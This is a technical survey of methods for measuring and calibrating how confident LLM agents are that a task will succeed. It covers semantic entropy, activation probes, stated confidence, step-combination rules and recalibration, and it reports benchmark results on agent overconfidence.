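If a model gives a different answer each time, it probably doesn't know. The simplest measure is the share of samples that give the most common answer, but free text needs some way to tell whether two differently worded answers agree. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in three steps, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains. First, sample several answers. Second, group the answers that mean the same, using a language model that checks whether each of two answers implies the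 other. Third, compute the entropy of the groups. With *p* as the share of samples in each group, the version in *HalluScan* (2026) is

semantic entropy = − sum of *p* log *p*

Suppose we ask the agent ten times whether anything uses backup_old, and it words its answer differently each time. Six answers mean that nothing does, three mean that the accounts program reads from it, and one means that the files don't settle it. In bits, the entropy is

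0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30

Treating each wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples, as if no two agreed. If all ten meant "nothing uses it", the semantic entropy would be 0.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts entropy into a confidence score with a formula that gives 1 when the entropy is zero and falls towards 0 as it rises. The conversion preserves the ranking, but it doesn't ensure that a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% success rate. Entropy can also be high without any real doubt when a question has several correct answers. If the engineer asks for one folder that is safe to delete and there are five, the samples may name different folders.

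A more serious failure occurs when the model repeats the same mistake. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes semantic entropy as a way to detect "confabulatory" answers, where the model makes something up. But if the agent never opened the configuration file, all ten samples draw on the same incomplete transcript, so the model may answer every time that nothing uses the folder, and the ten answers are not independent evidence. Ten matching answers are also weak evidence that the model is consistent, because they are compatible with it giving a different answer up to 26% of the time.

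Sampling also takes a lot of computation if each sample is a whole run. Li and colleagues ran each task eight times and compared ten measures of agreement among the runs with the confidence the agent stated in a single run. For both models they tested, stated confidence was better on the two sets of web-browsing questions, while one version of semantic entropy was better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. For short factual answers, *The First Token Knows* (2026) proposes replacing sampling with the entropy of the first token in a single answer, which takes little computation but requires a separate threshold for each subject area.

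### When two commands count as the same answer

Semantic entropy groups sentences by meaning, and the equivalent for actions is to group them by effect. The commands `rm -r backup_old` and `find backup_old -delete` look different, but both delete the folder. `rm -r backup_old*` and `rm -r backup_old *` differ by only one space, but the first deletes everything whose name begins with `backup_old`, while the second deletes `backup_old` and every other visible file and folder beside it.

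A measure of textual similarity would get both pairs wrong, and comparing the structure of commands doesn't solve the problem. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) compares shell commands by their grammatical form and ignores the specific paths. That suits its purpose of working out which actions deserve credit during training, but it would make deleting backup_old look much like deleting backup_tmp.

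Lin and colleagues similarly note that two differently worded database queries can return the same rows, and that two identical calls to an online service can return different results if something changed between them. So when whole runs disagree, part of the disagreement may come from the environment rather than the model.

One solution is to run each sampled command on a copy of the server and compare the files that remain. This would distinguish the two commands that differ by a space, but it wouldn't reveal that the accounts program will fail next month. Before a deletion, it therefore makes more sense to sample answers to the factual question "Does anything use this folder?" than to sample commands.

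### Training a probe on activations

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from those numbers, such as whether the agent will succeed. The simplest kind is linear:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*))

Here **h** is the list of activations, and training on past runs with known outcomes determines the weights **w** and the constant *b*. The probe adds almost no computation to a run because the model computes **h** anyway.

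Activations can carry information about errors before any error appears in the text. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained probes on three small models that played a crafting game and used a simulated online shop, and the probes could predict failure from the first round. At that point, the agent's visible behaviour, such as error messages and output length, predicted failure barely better than chance. It became informative only around the third or fourth round, when more than a third of the runs had already finished.

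Long reasoning can make a linear probe less useful. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts success from activations before the model writes anything. On GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 on one measure, while a small neural network using the same activations reached 0.76. But when predicting exact success rates, the network lost more accuracy than the linear probe did.

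### How coding agents rated their own work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, from February 2026, researchers asked for stated confidence at several points in the same tasks. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which agents change real software projects. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success:

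- Before the work, the estimator read the task and the project's files but couldn't run or change anything.
- During the work, it judged the attempt so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished change. One prompt asked whether the change was correct, and another told the reviewer to look for bugs first.

With the ordinary prompt, reviewers put the average chance of success at 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. The actual success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%.

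| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence before the work (points) | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| Overconfidence after the work | 39 | 55 | 34 |
| Overconfidence after looking for bugs | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

For every model, even the best prompts did worse than always giving that model's success rate as the estimate. The prompts got Brier scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, while the constant estimate would have got 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

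For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews did afterward, although the reviewers had more information. The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% intervals for GPT's AUROC overlap heavily, at 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, as do Claude's, at 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Even with no real difference, three independent comparisons would all favor the same method about one time in four.

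The researchers suggest that when a change looks plausible, the reviewer gives too little weight to how hard the task was. In one task, a web browser needed a new dark-mode setting. The estimator gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the exact name of the setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. The reviewer gave the finished change 82% because its logic "seems sound", but the change failed.

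The agents' estimates of their chance of success usually fell as they worked, on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. Average confidence on successful attempts stayed within 5 points of average confidence on failed ones, so the drop did little to show which attempts were going wrong. Claude's average fell from 58% to 17%, and slightly more on attempts that succeeded. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 by halfway.

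Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence for every model but raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, a one-line fix to a library catalogue failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another function would still leave the new field out of the results.

But when most attempts fail, a prompt that makes the model more pessimistic about everything would also reduce overconfidence. To test for this, the researchers measured how far the estimate for each attempt fell when they switched to the bug-finding prompt. If the prompt finds real problems rather than lowering every estimate equally, the estimates should fall further for failed attempts than for successful ones.

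| Average fall in the estimate (points) | Successful attempts | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 |

For GPT, the bug-finding prompt seems to have added no information. *Platt scaling*, which fits a simple curve from scores to success rates, reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01 using only the ordinary reviews, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled scores probably stay fairly close to 35% for every task, which would make them little more useful than a constant. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt may have uncovered real bugs, but neither difference is statistically significant.

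Asking another model for a second opinion may not make the estimate more accurate. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own changes an average 74% chance of being right and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. When predicting before the work began whether the attempt would pass, all three models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

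Li and colleagues may have found that stated confidence ranks so much better because their agents rated work they had just done and could test as they went, while the SWE-bench Pro reviewers could only read files. Coding is a less likely explanation, and not a complete one, because three of Li and colleagues' models reached 0.79 to 0.87 at the end of command-line tasks. The models and tasks also differed.

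The two studies agree more closely about doubt in the middle of a task. Halfway through the web-research tasks, no signal that Li and colleagues tested had a mean AUROC above 0.60. They think this is because agents often switch lines of search, so early confidence concerns a path that the agent later abandons. Halfway through command-line tasks, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78, perhaps because commands leave lasting changes that make it harder to switch approaches. By that reasoning, mid-task doubt should also have been informative on SWE-bench Pro, but it wasn't for GPT and Claude.

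### Confidence from internal representations

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, September 2026) compared activations with token probabilities in agents. Three open coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes and DeepSeek-Coder, worked in a Linux command line (Bash), a database (SQL) and Python, with at most ten turns per run. The researchers tested two methods based on activations.

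*Latent trajectory dynamics* measures how far the activations move between stages of a run, such as from reasoning to action and from action to feedback. One of its measures is

distance = 1 − (**h**₁ · **h**₂) / (|**h**₁| |**h**₂|)

which is 0 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The method summarises these movements in 28 numbers and predicts success from them with a logistic model.

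The *action representation probe* takes the last layer's activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run, compresses the result to 64 numbers and feeds those to a logistic model. It leaves out the final "submit" action so that it can't rely on how the run ended.

There were also two methods for comparison. One used the average token probability over the run. The other, from *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used 48 features of how token probabilities change from step to step. (How best to combine signals over a whole run is a separate question.) The AUROCs were:

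| Model and environment | Average token probability | 48 token features | Movement of activations | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | **0.81** |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | **0.84** |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.65 | **0.71** |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | **0.70** |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | **0.84** |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 | **0.72** |
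| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 0.48 | 0.70 | **0.73** | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.62 | **0.79** |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 | **0.78** |

In each of the nine settings, one of the internal methods had the best AUROC and Brier score, but it was not always the same method. The action probe beat the 48 token features in eight settings, and the movement of activations beat them in five.

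The methods rank differently on calibration. Those based on token probabilities had the lowest ECE in six of the nine settings, and in four of those six the best method was the average token probability. For DeepSeek on the Bash tasks, the average token probability had an ECE of 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. After recalibration its estimates were almost constant, and its Brier score of 0.175 was nearly the same as the 0.174 from answering 22.5% (DeepSeek's success rate) every time.

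Mammen and colleagues didn't compare their methods with stated confidence or repeated sampling, so the study can't show that probes are the best signal available. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### Whether a probe survives a new task or model

Mammen and colleagues trained each probe on some tasks and tested it on others from the same environment, with the same model, so their results don't show whether a probe trained on database queries would work on shell commands. They also ran each task only once, so every comparison between a success and a failure involved two different tasks. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting which tasks are hard.

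*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) shows how large this effect can be, using an example of two programming tasks that an agent attempts ten times each. The agent solves the first task nine times and the second task once. A predictor that scores each run by its task's success rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but it can't distinguish the one failure on the first task from the nine successes.

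They then trained linear probes on two open models that had attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times each, and compared each run only with other runs of the same task. After one to ten turns, the average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The activations almost perfectly identified which software project the agent was working on. The second model's data ruled out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal.

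Ruan and colleagues tested their probes on unseen tasks, but the probes may still have been detecting how hard those tasks looked. The estimates made on SWE-bench Pro before the agent starts work can only reflect difficulty, because there is no run yet to judge. Such estimates help in deciding whether to give an agent a task, but not in deciding whether a particular run has gone wrong.

The action probe may still do better than 0.51 within a task, since it uses the whole run rather than the first few turns. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got 0.656 on complete runs, using features of the agent's visible behaviour. Nobody seems to have tried the action probe on repeated runs of one task.

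Most of the evidence on changes in the type of task comes from factual questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that both simple probes and more elaborate detectors perform at near-random levels outside the data they were trained on. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, got better results by changing the training labels. An ordinary probe can score well just by learning, for example, that wrong answers tend to be longer. So the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Because right and wrong answers were each followed by "True" and "False" equally often, the length of the answer no longer helped.

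On Google's small Gemma 2 model, an ordinary probe trained on one set of trivia questions scored 0.77 on that set, 0.65 on a second and 0.54 on a third. The probe trained on the new labels scored 0.76, 0.74 and 0.65. It transferred better than the ordinary probe in five of six tests across three models, though it scored only 0.57 to 0.68 on the third set. The new probes also read the activations at a different token, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. These tests all used trivia questions, and as of August 2026, Lin and colleagues had found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can judge an agent's actions.

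Changing the model is even harder, because the weights in **w** apply to particular positions in one model's activations, and another model uses those positions differently or has a different number of them. Mammen and colleagues trained separate probes for each model. Upgrading the model will probably require collecting new runs and training a new probe.

The probe's advantage over token probabilities therefore looks real when the model and the kind of task stay the same. There is little reason yet to expect that advantage on a new kind of task, and a new model would need its own probe.

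### Choosing a signal

Stated confidence is the place to start with a closed model. The agent should state its confidence in a specific claim, such as "nothing uses backup_old", rather than in the task as a whole, and should do so at the end of the task or just before an irreversible action. If a separate reviewer makes the estimate, it should be able to run tests and be told to look for bugs. If the provider returns token probabilities, P(True) or the digit method uses more of the information in the model's answer for almost no extra cost.

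Repeated sampling is worth the extra compute when a decision is irreversible and the answer is short. It is more informative if the samples don't all start from the same transcript. For backup_old, several fresh runs could each search for the folder's name, since a new run might open the configuration file that the first one missed.

The estimate can also come from the text of the agent's reasoning, if the provider shows it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories* (Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin) uses a second model to judge how abstract or detailed each part of the reasoning is, then trains a classifier on how this changes over the run. The classifier predicted a coding agent's failures with an AUROC of 0.89, though this may partly reflect task difficulty. The paper also reports negative results on a set of graduate-level science questions and on one model's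 reasoning. Like a probe, the classifier needs past runs with known outcomes.

An open model allows all of this and a probe as well. A probe makes sense for an agent that does the same kind of work every day and has a few hundred runs with known outcomes. (The smallest set that Mammen and colleagues used had 200 tasks.) The probe needs two tests before anyone relies on it. The first is to hold back one whole type of task from training and test the probe on that type. The second is to run some tasks ten times each and check whether the probe can tell the good runs from the bad ones.

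The agent's overall success rate and its success rate on that type of task are useful baselines for any signal, and neither requires a model. If the agent has been right about 95 of the last 100 folders, it shouldn't use a signal to choose which folder to delete next unless that signal has a better Brier score than a constant prediction of 0.95.

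## Estimating the chance that a whole task will succeed

To free up the disk, the agent has to find the large folders, work out which ones are in use, delete the right ones and check that the server still runs. The engineer wants to know the chance that the whole task will succeed. Multiplying the agent's confidence in each step can give a badly wrong estimate, even if the confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated.

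### Why step confidences don't multiply

Lin and colleagues demonstrate this with a coin. A task has two steps, both of which must succeed, and a single toss of a fair coin decides both. The agent's confidence of 1/2 in each step is perfectly calibrated, because each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying the two confidences gives the task a 1/4 chance of success.

If both steps succeed on heads, the task actually succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task never succeeds. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can be right in both. For two steps, the missing quantity is the correlation *ρ* between their outcomes:

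chance that both succeed = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two steps each have a 1/2 chance of success and their outcomes have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both succeed is 1/4 + *ρ*/4, which is 1/2 when *ρ* is 1 and 0 when *ρ* is −1. For tasks with more than two steps, the success probability of each step and the correlation between every pair of steps aren't enough to determine the chance that all of them succeed.

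An agent's errors tend to be positively correlated, because later steps build on earlier ones. Suppose an agent checks ten folders against one log, and there is a 5% chance that the whole log is wrong. Each check has a 95% chance of being right, and multiplying these chances gives a 60% chance that all ten are right, but the true chance is 95%. The agent could correctly multiply the chance that each step succeeds *given that all the earlier ones did*, but it often doesn't know whether they did.

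Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step gives an estimate of the chance that the whole task will succeed. This estimate is too low when successes on the steps are positively correlated, and too high when the agent is overconfident about the steps. Lin and colleagues measured both effects. On chains of four unrelated questions, the expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for individual steps but 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain. In the one condition with a measurable correlation, overconfidence shifted the estimate by 0.468, while correlation shifted it by only 0.048.

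Correlation between steps had a larger effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent had up to 50 steps per task. A step counted as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.490, but the share of runs with no wrong step in those 20 was 0.622. For all 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274.

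### Agents that retry and repair

Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but an agent can often try again. If a task has five steps that each work 80% of the time, the product is 33%. If the agent notices every failure and can retry each step once with the same odds, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole task succeeds 82% of the time.

But repairs take time. In the ALFWorld runs that went wrong, Qwen3.5-9B made its first wrong step about a third of the way through and Llama-3.1-8B about a fifth. Both gave that step a confidence of about 85% on average. The agent got back to where it had been in roughly 60% of these runs, but only 10% of them succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the mistake, though some runs probably failed because their tasks were harder.

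A task can also fail without a single wrong step, because a step that makes no progress still counts as correct. The published figures imply that about 22% of Qwen's runs with no wrong step failed. An estimate for the whole task therefore has to be compared with the task's outcome, not with a product of step results.

### Doubt that shrinks when the agent learns something

Oh and colleagues start from a more general formula for the uncertainty in a run:

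total = uncertainty in the request + sum over turns of (uncertainty in the action + uncertainty in what comes back)

Each term is conditional on everything earlier in the run. Several older methods are special cases. Keeping only the final answer's term gives the usual measure for a single question, keeping only the largest term selects the step with the lowest confidence, and weighting the terms gives an average.

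No term can be negative, so the total never falls during a run, even though a reply or a lookup can reduce the agent's doubt about its task. Oh and colleagues argue that most existing methods model how uncertainty spreads from step to step but leave out how the agent reduces it. An estimate should depend on the kind of action the agent took, so that a useful answer can lower the uncertainty.

The total can be a misleading guide to whether a run will end well, because it measures how predictable the run is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nothing uses the folder backup_old. A reckless agent always deletes such folders, and the command always returns the same message, so its turns add zero bits, but it is wrong half the time. A careful agent asks the head of accounts, who always knows, and deletes the folder only if she says nothing uses it. Her answer adds one bit, and the agent is never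 wrong.

Oh and colleagues tried averaging a signal over each run on τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers. With GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 handling retail and telecom requests, this gave AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. Late in the telecom runs, average uncertainty fell more sharply in those that failed than in those that succeeded. The researchers make a good case against simply accumulating uncertainty, but they only outline a replacement.

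### Combining the steps with weights

Suppose an agent's confidence over five steps is 0.95, 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.95. The usual ways of combining these numbers disagree widely:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.49 |
| Take the lowest | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.88 |
| Take the last | 0.95 |

Which of these is most sensible depends on what the third step was. Uncertainty about which log to open first hardly matters, but if the step was a deletion, it may decide the outcome. *SAUP* (2024) weights each step's uncertainty by the agent's situation at that point. If the third step is the deletion and gets a weight of 0.6, with 0.1 for each of the others, the weighted average is 0.74. Such scores must be compared with real outcomes before 0.74 can be treated as a probability of success.

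### Sampling the paths not taken

Learning those weights takes runs with known outcomes from the same kind of task. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, avoid this by sampling. They split the uncertainty of each decision into an *intrinsic* part, which remains when the earlier decisions are fixed, and an *extrinsic* part, which the decision inherits because those earlier decisions could have gone differently. The method works like this:

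1. At the first step, sample ten possible decisions and pick one at random, favouring the likelier ones.
2. Carry it out, sample ten decisions for the next step, and continue until the task ends.
3. At each step, measure the intrinsic part from the probabilities of the sampled decisions.
4. Add an inherited part, which is larger the more the alternatives at earlier steps differed from the decision picked.
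5. Correct for the length of the run, repeat everything ten times, and average the runs that end in the answer under review.

On command-line tasks, UProp had a mean AUROC of 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for averaging the entropy of the steps in the same samples. On questions that required several look-ups, UProp scored 0.628 and entropy averaging 0.593. Removing the inherited part lowered UProp's score on the command-line tasks by 4 to 7 points. The gain of 2 to 4 points over entropy averaging is a better measure of what the idea adds, because UProp without the inherited part did worse on average than entropy averaging.

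That is a small gain for the work required. For a five-step task, UProp needs 500 sampled decisions and ten complete runs, so a task that deletes files from a server would need ten copies of that server. UProp also compares decisions by their spelling, so it would treat two `rm` commands that differ by one space as nearly identical. Like other sampling methods, it misses any mistake the agent makes every time.

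### Training a model on the whole run

*Holistic Trajectory Calibration* (HTC), from *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, needs only one run per task, plus a few hundred past runs with known outcomes. It records the probability of every token the agent wrote and summarizes these probabilities in 48 numbers. The numbers cover how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the first and last steps, and simple facts like the number of steps. A logistic model uses them to estimate the probability of success. A reduced version leaves out most of the 48 numbers.

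The researchers tested HTC on eight benchmarks, mostly question sets that agents answered using tools. This table covers three: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam. "Last step" is the average token probability at the final step, adjusted by *temperature scaling*, which uses a single number to adjust all scores.

| | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, last step | ECE, reduced HTC | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, last step | AUROC, reduced HTC |
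|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

The large drop in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam may have little to do with the 48 numbers. The agent seems to have failed about nine times in ten, judging by the scores. Temperature scaling can lower a high score towards 50% but not below it, so it couldn't reach 10%. A baseline that could be fitted to the low success rate would have closed much of the gap. HTC ranked the runs only slightly better than the last step did. Its gain on GPQA is more convincing.

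HTC has mixed results when it is moved to a new kind of task. After training on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, it ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as a version trained on that benchmark (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644), but its estimates of the success rate were much less accurate (ECE 0.504 against 0.031). Moving from SimpleQA to GPQA made both ranking and calibration worse. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, a model trained on the other seven benchmarks had a lower ECE than one trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but a worse Brier score and AUROC.

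HTC needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with some closed models. The action probe of Mammen and colleagues usually ranked runs better than HTC did. In the main HTC experiments, the method rates finished runs, but an agent about to delete backup_old needs an estimate during the task.

### Checking estimates during a run

Lin and colleagues define the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE) to score such estimates. At chosen points in each run, the agent or another method estimates the chance that the task will succeed. TC-ECE pairs each estimate with the final outcome of its run, then applies the ordinary ECE calculation to all the pairs together.

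Pooling the pairs from all steps can hide large errors. Suppose 100 runs start, the agent gives each a 60% chance at step 1, and 70 succeed. Fifty of the 100 runs are still going at step 10, where the agent again says 60%, but only 20 of those succeed. Of the 150 estimates of 60%, 90 were for runs that succeeded, so the TC-ECE is zero. Yet the agent's estimates were 10 points too low at step 1 and 20 points too high at step 10.

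Something similar happened in their experiment. Two models had at most six steps to answer each of 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Two others worked in ALFWorld with the 50-step limit. At every step, the agent stated its chance of eventually succeeding. The gaps below are stated confidence minus success rate, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
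|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 0.248 | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | +30 | +83 |

All four were far too confident late in the run, when a warning would have mattered most, though Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 estimates. For Qwen2.5-32B, correcting all the estimates with one curve cut the TC-ECE to 0.028 but hardly changed the late gaps. So a report should give the gap at each stage of the run, with its sign, as well as the overall score.

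Late in a run, the two ALFWorld models also underestimated the chance that their current action was right but overestimated the chance of finishing the task. Someone who checked only the step confidences would have expected the models to be too cautious.

### What the step number already tells

Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. In ALFWorld, the baseline was much better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, with AUROCs of 0.755 and 0.768, compared with 0.533 for Qwen's stated confidence and 0.293 for Llama's. Llama tended to state higher confidence in the runs that failed. Reversing its confidence ranking would have raised its AUROC to 0.707, still below the baseline's.

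The step number predicts success there because successful runs stop early and failing ones continue to the limit. The easiest kind of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. On HotpotQA, the step number predicted little because most runs were about equally short. Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the baseline but was much worse calibrated. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was too small to be sure of. Stated confidence may add information on only some tasks, so each company has to test it with its own agent. The long runs all came from small models, so a stronger agent might do better.

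*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found the same problem in a model trained specifically to predict its own outcome. The model's confidence had AUROCs of 0.681 in ALFWorld, 0.722 in a text adventure and 0.850 in an online shop. Predictions from step number and output length alone had AUROCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, which were higher in the first two environments and lower in the shop.

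Hathidara addresses this by comparing attempts at the same task, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did, and also at the same step. In ALFWorld, a trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

### Runs that never reach the late steps

Late estimates come only from runs that are still going, which aren't a representative sample of all runs. In the invented example, the 50 runs that ended before step 10 all succeeded, so an agent that kept estimating 70% would be perfectly calibrated at step 1 and 30 points too high at step 10. The gap between estimated and actual success may therefore rise without the agent having grown more confident, because it failed to account for the lower success rate of unfinished runs.

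The late overconfidence still matters to anyone watching a run at step 40, because that run belongs to the group that lasted that long. An estimate at step 40 should be judged only against that group. The groups shrink quickly with each step, and Lin and colleagues advise reporting small ones with their sizes. In the first HotpotQA experiment, their minimum of 30 estimates per group excluded steps 5 and 6, which had the largest gaps.

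A baseline can also gain an unfair advantage by using the total length of the run, which is unknown until the run ends. Adding it raised the baseline's AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.562 to 0.645. If low estimates cause runs to be stopped, the late groups contain only runs with estimates high enough to continue, and there is no record of how the others would have ended. The test should let every run finish, in a copy of the server if necessary.

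### What to log at each step

Most of these estimates are impossible to reconstruct afterwards unless the software saved the right things during the run. For each step, it should record:

- the step number, the step limit, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools;
- the action and its type, such as reading, searching, asking or changing something, and whether it can be undone;
- the agent's confidence in this action and, separately, in the whole task, both stated before the result comes back;
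- the token probabilities, if the provider returns them;
- what the agent expected the tool to return and what it did return;
- whether the step retries or repairs an earlier one, and which one.

The expected result is easy to leave out of the record. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) suggests using the agent's token probabilities to predict whether a call will succeed, partly succeed, fail or come back empty. The confidence carried over from earlier steps is then multiplied by the probability the agent gave the actual outcome. If the agent gave an empty search result a 5% chance and got one, its confidence would fall to 5% of its previous value. Nobody has yet tested this on agents, but recording the predictions would also show whether the agent expected its search for backup_old to find something.

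Every run also needs a final outcome, preferably from a program that checks the server, and a reason for ending, such as success, the step limit or a person stepping in. Even a modest number of outcomes is useful. On HotpotQA, confidence corrected using 25 runs was better calibrated than the raw stated confidence in about three-quarters of trials, and with 200 runs it nearly always was. More outcomes did not make the estimates better at identifying runs that would fail.

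## Recalibrating and training the agent's confidence

A company that has recorded its agent's confidence and how each task ended can use *recalibration*, which adjusts confidence scores to match observed success rates without changing the model. If the company has access to the model's weights, it can also train the model to give more accurate confidence scores.

### Three ways to adjust a score

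*Temperature scaling* and *Platt scaling* both start by converting a score *s* to log-odds:

*z* = log(*s* / (1 − *s*))

They then convert *z* back to a probability after changing it:

temperature scaling: new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

Platt scaling: new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*az* + *b*)))

The constants *T*, *a* and *b* are the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. In Platt scaling, *b* can also shift all the scores up or down.

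*Isotonic regression* finds the new confidences with the best Brier score such that a higher old score never gets a lower new one. It doesn't assume a particular curve. It takes the success rate at each score and merges neighbouring scores whose rates are in the wrong order. If the agent succeeds on 20 of 40 tasks at 0.6 but only 8 of 20 at 0.7, both scores become 28/60, or 0.47. Lin and colleagues trace recalibration to papers from 1999 and 2002.

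In the earlier made-up record of 100 tasks, the agent gave a confidence of 0.9 on 60 tasks and succeeded on 75% of them. It gave 0.6 on the other 40 and succeeded on 50%.

| Method | 0.9 becomes | 0.6 becomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Temperature scaling, *T* = 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.2135 | 0.63 |
| Platt scaling or isotonic regression | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.63 |

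Platt scaling fits both groups exactly with *a* = 0.61 and *b* = −0.25. This removes the penalty for overconfidence, so the adjusted scores have a lower Brier score than the constant answer of 0.65, which scored 0.2275. The tasks stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, and recalibration can't make an agent better at telling its successes from its failures.

### Fitting on some tasks and checking on others

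The 0.2125 is slightly optimistic because it was measured on the same 100 tasks used to set the new confidences. With 45 successes in 60, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%. If the true rates are 75% and 50%, confidences fitted to 100 such tasks would have an average score of about 0.217 on new tasks. That is still better than 0.23, but only *held-out data*, meaning tasks not used in the fitting, can confirm it. All the steps and attempts from one task should go on the same side of the split, or the test will contain near-copies of the data used for fitting.

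Isotonic regression can set the agent's highest confidence too high. If the agent succeeded on all 30 tasks at that level, the method sets the confidence to 1, and the agent would then delete backup_old without asking, however large the potential loss. But 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure lowers the confidence to 31/32, or about 0.97, and the agent would then ask before deleting.

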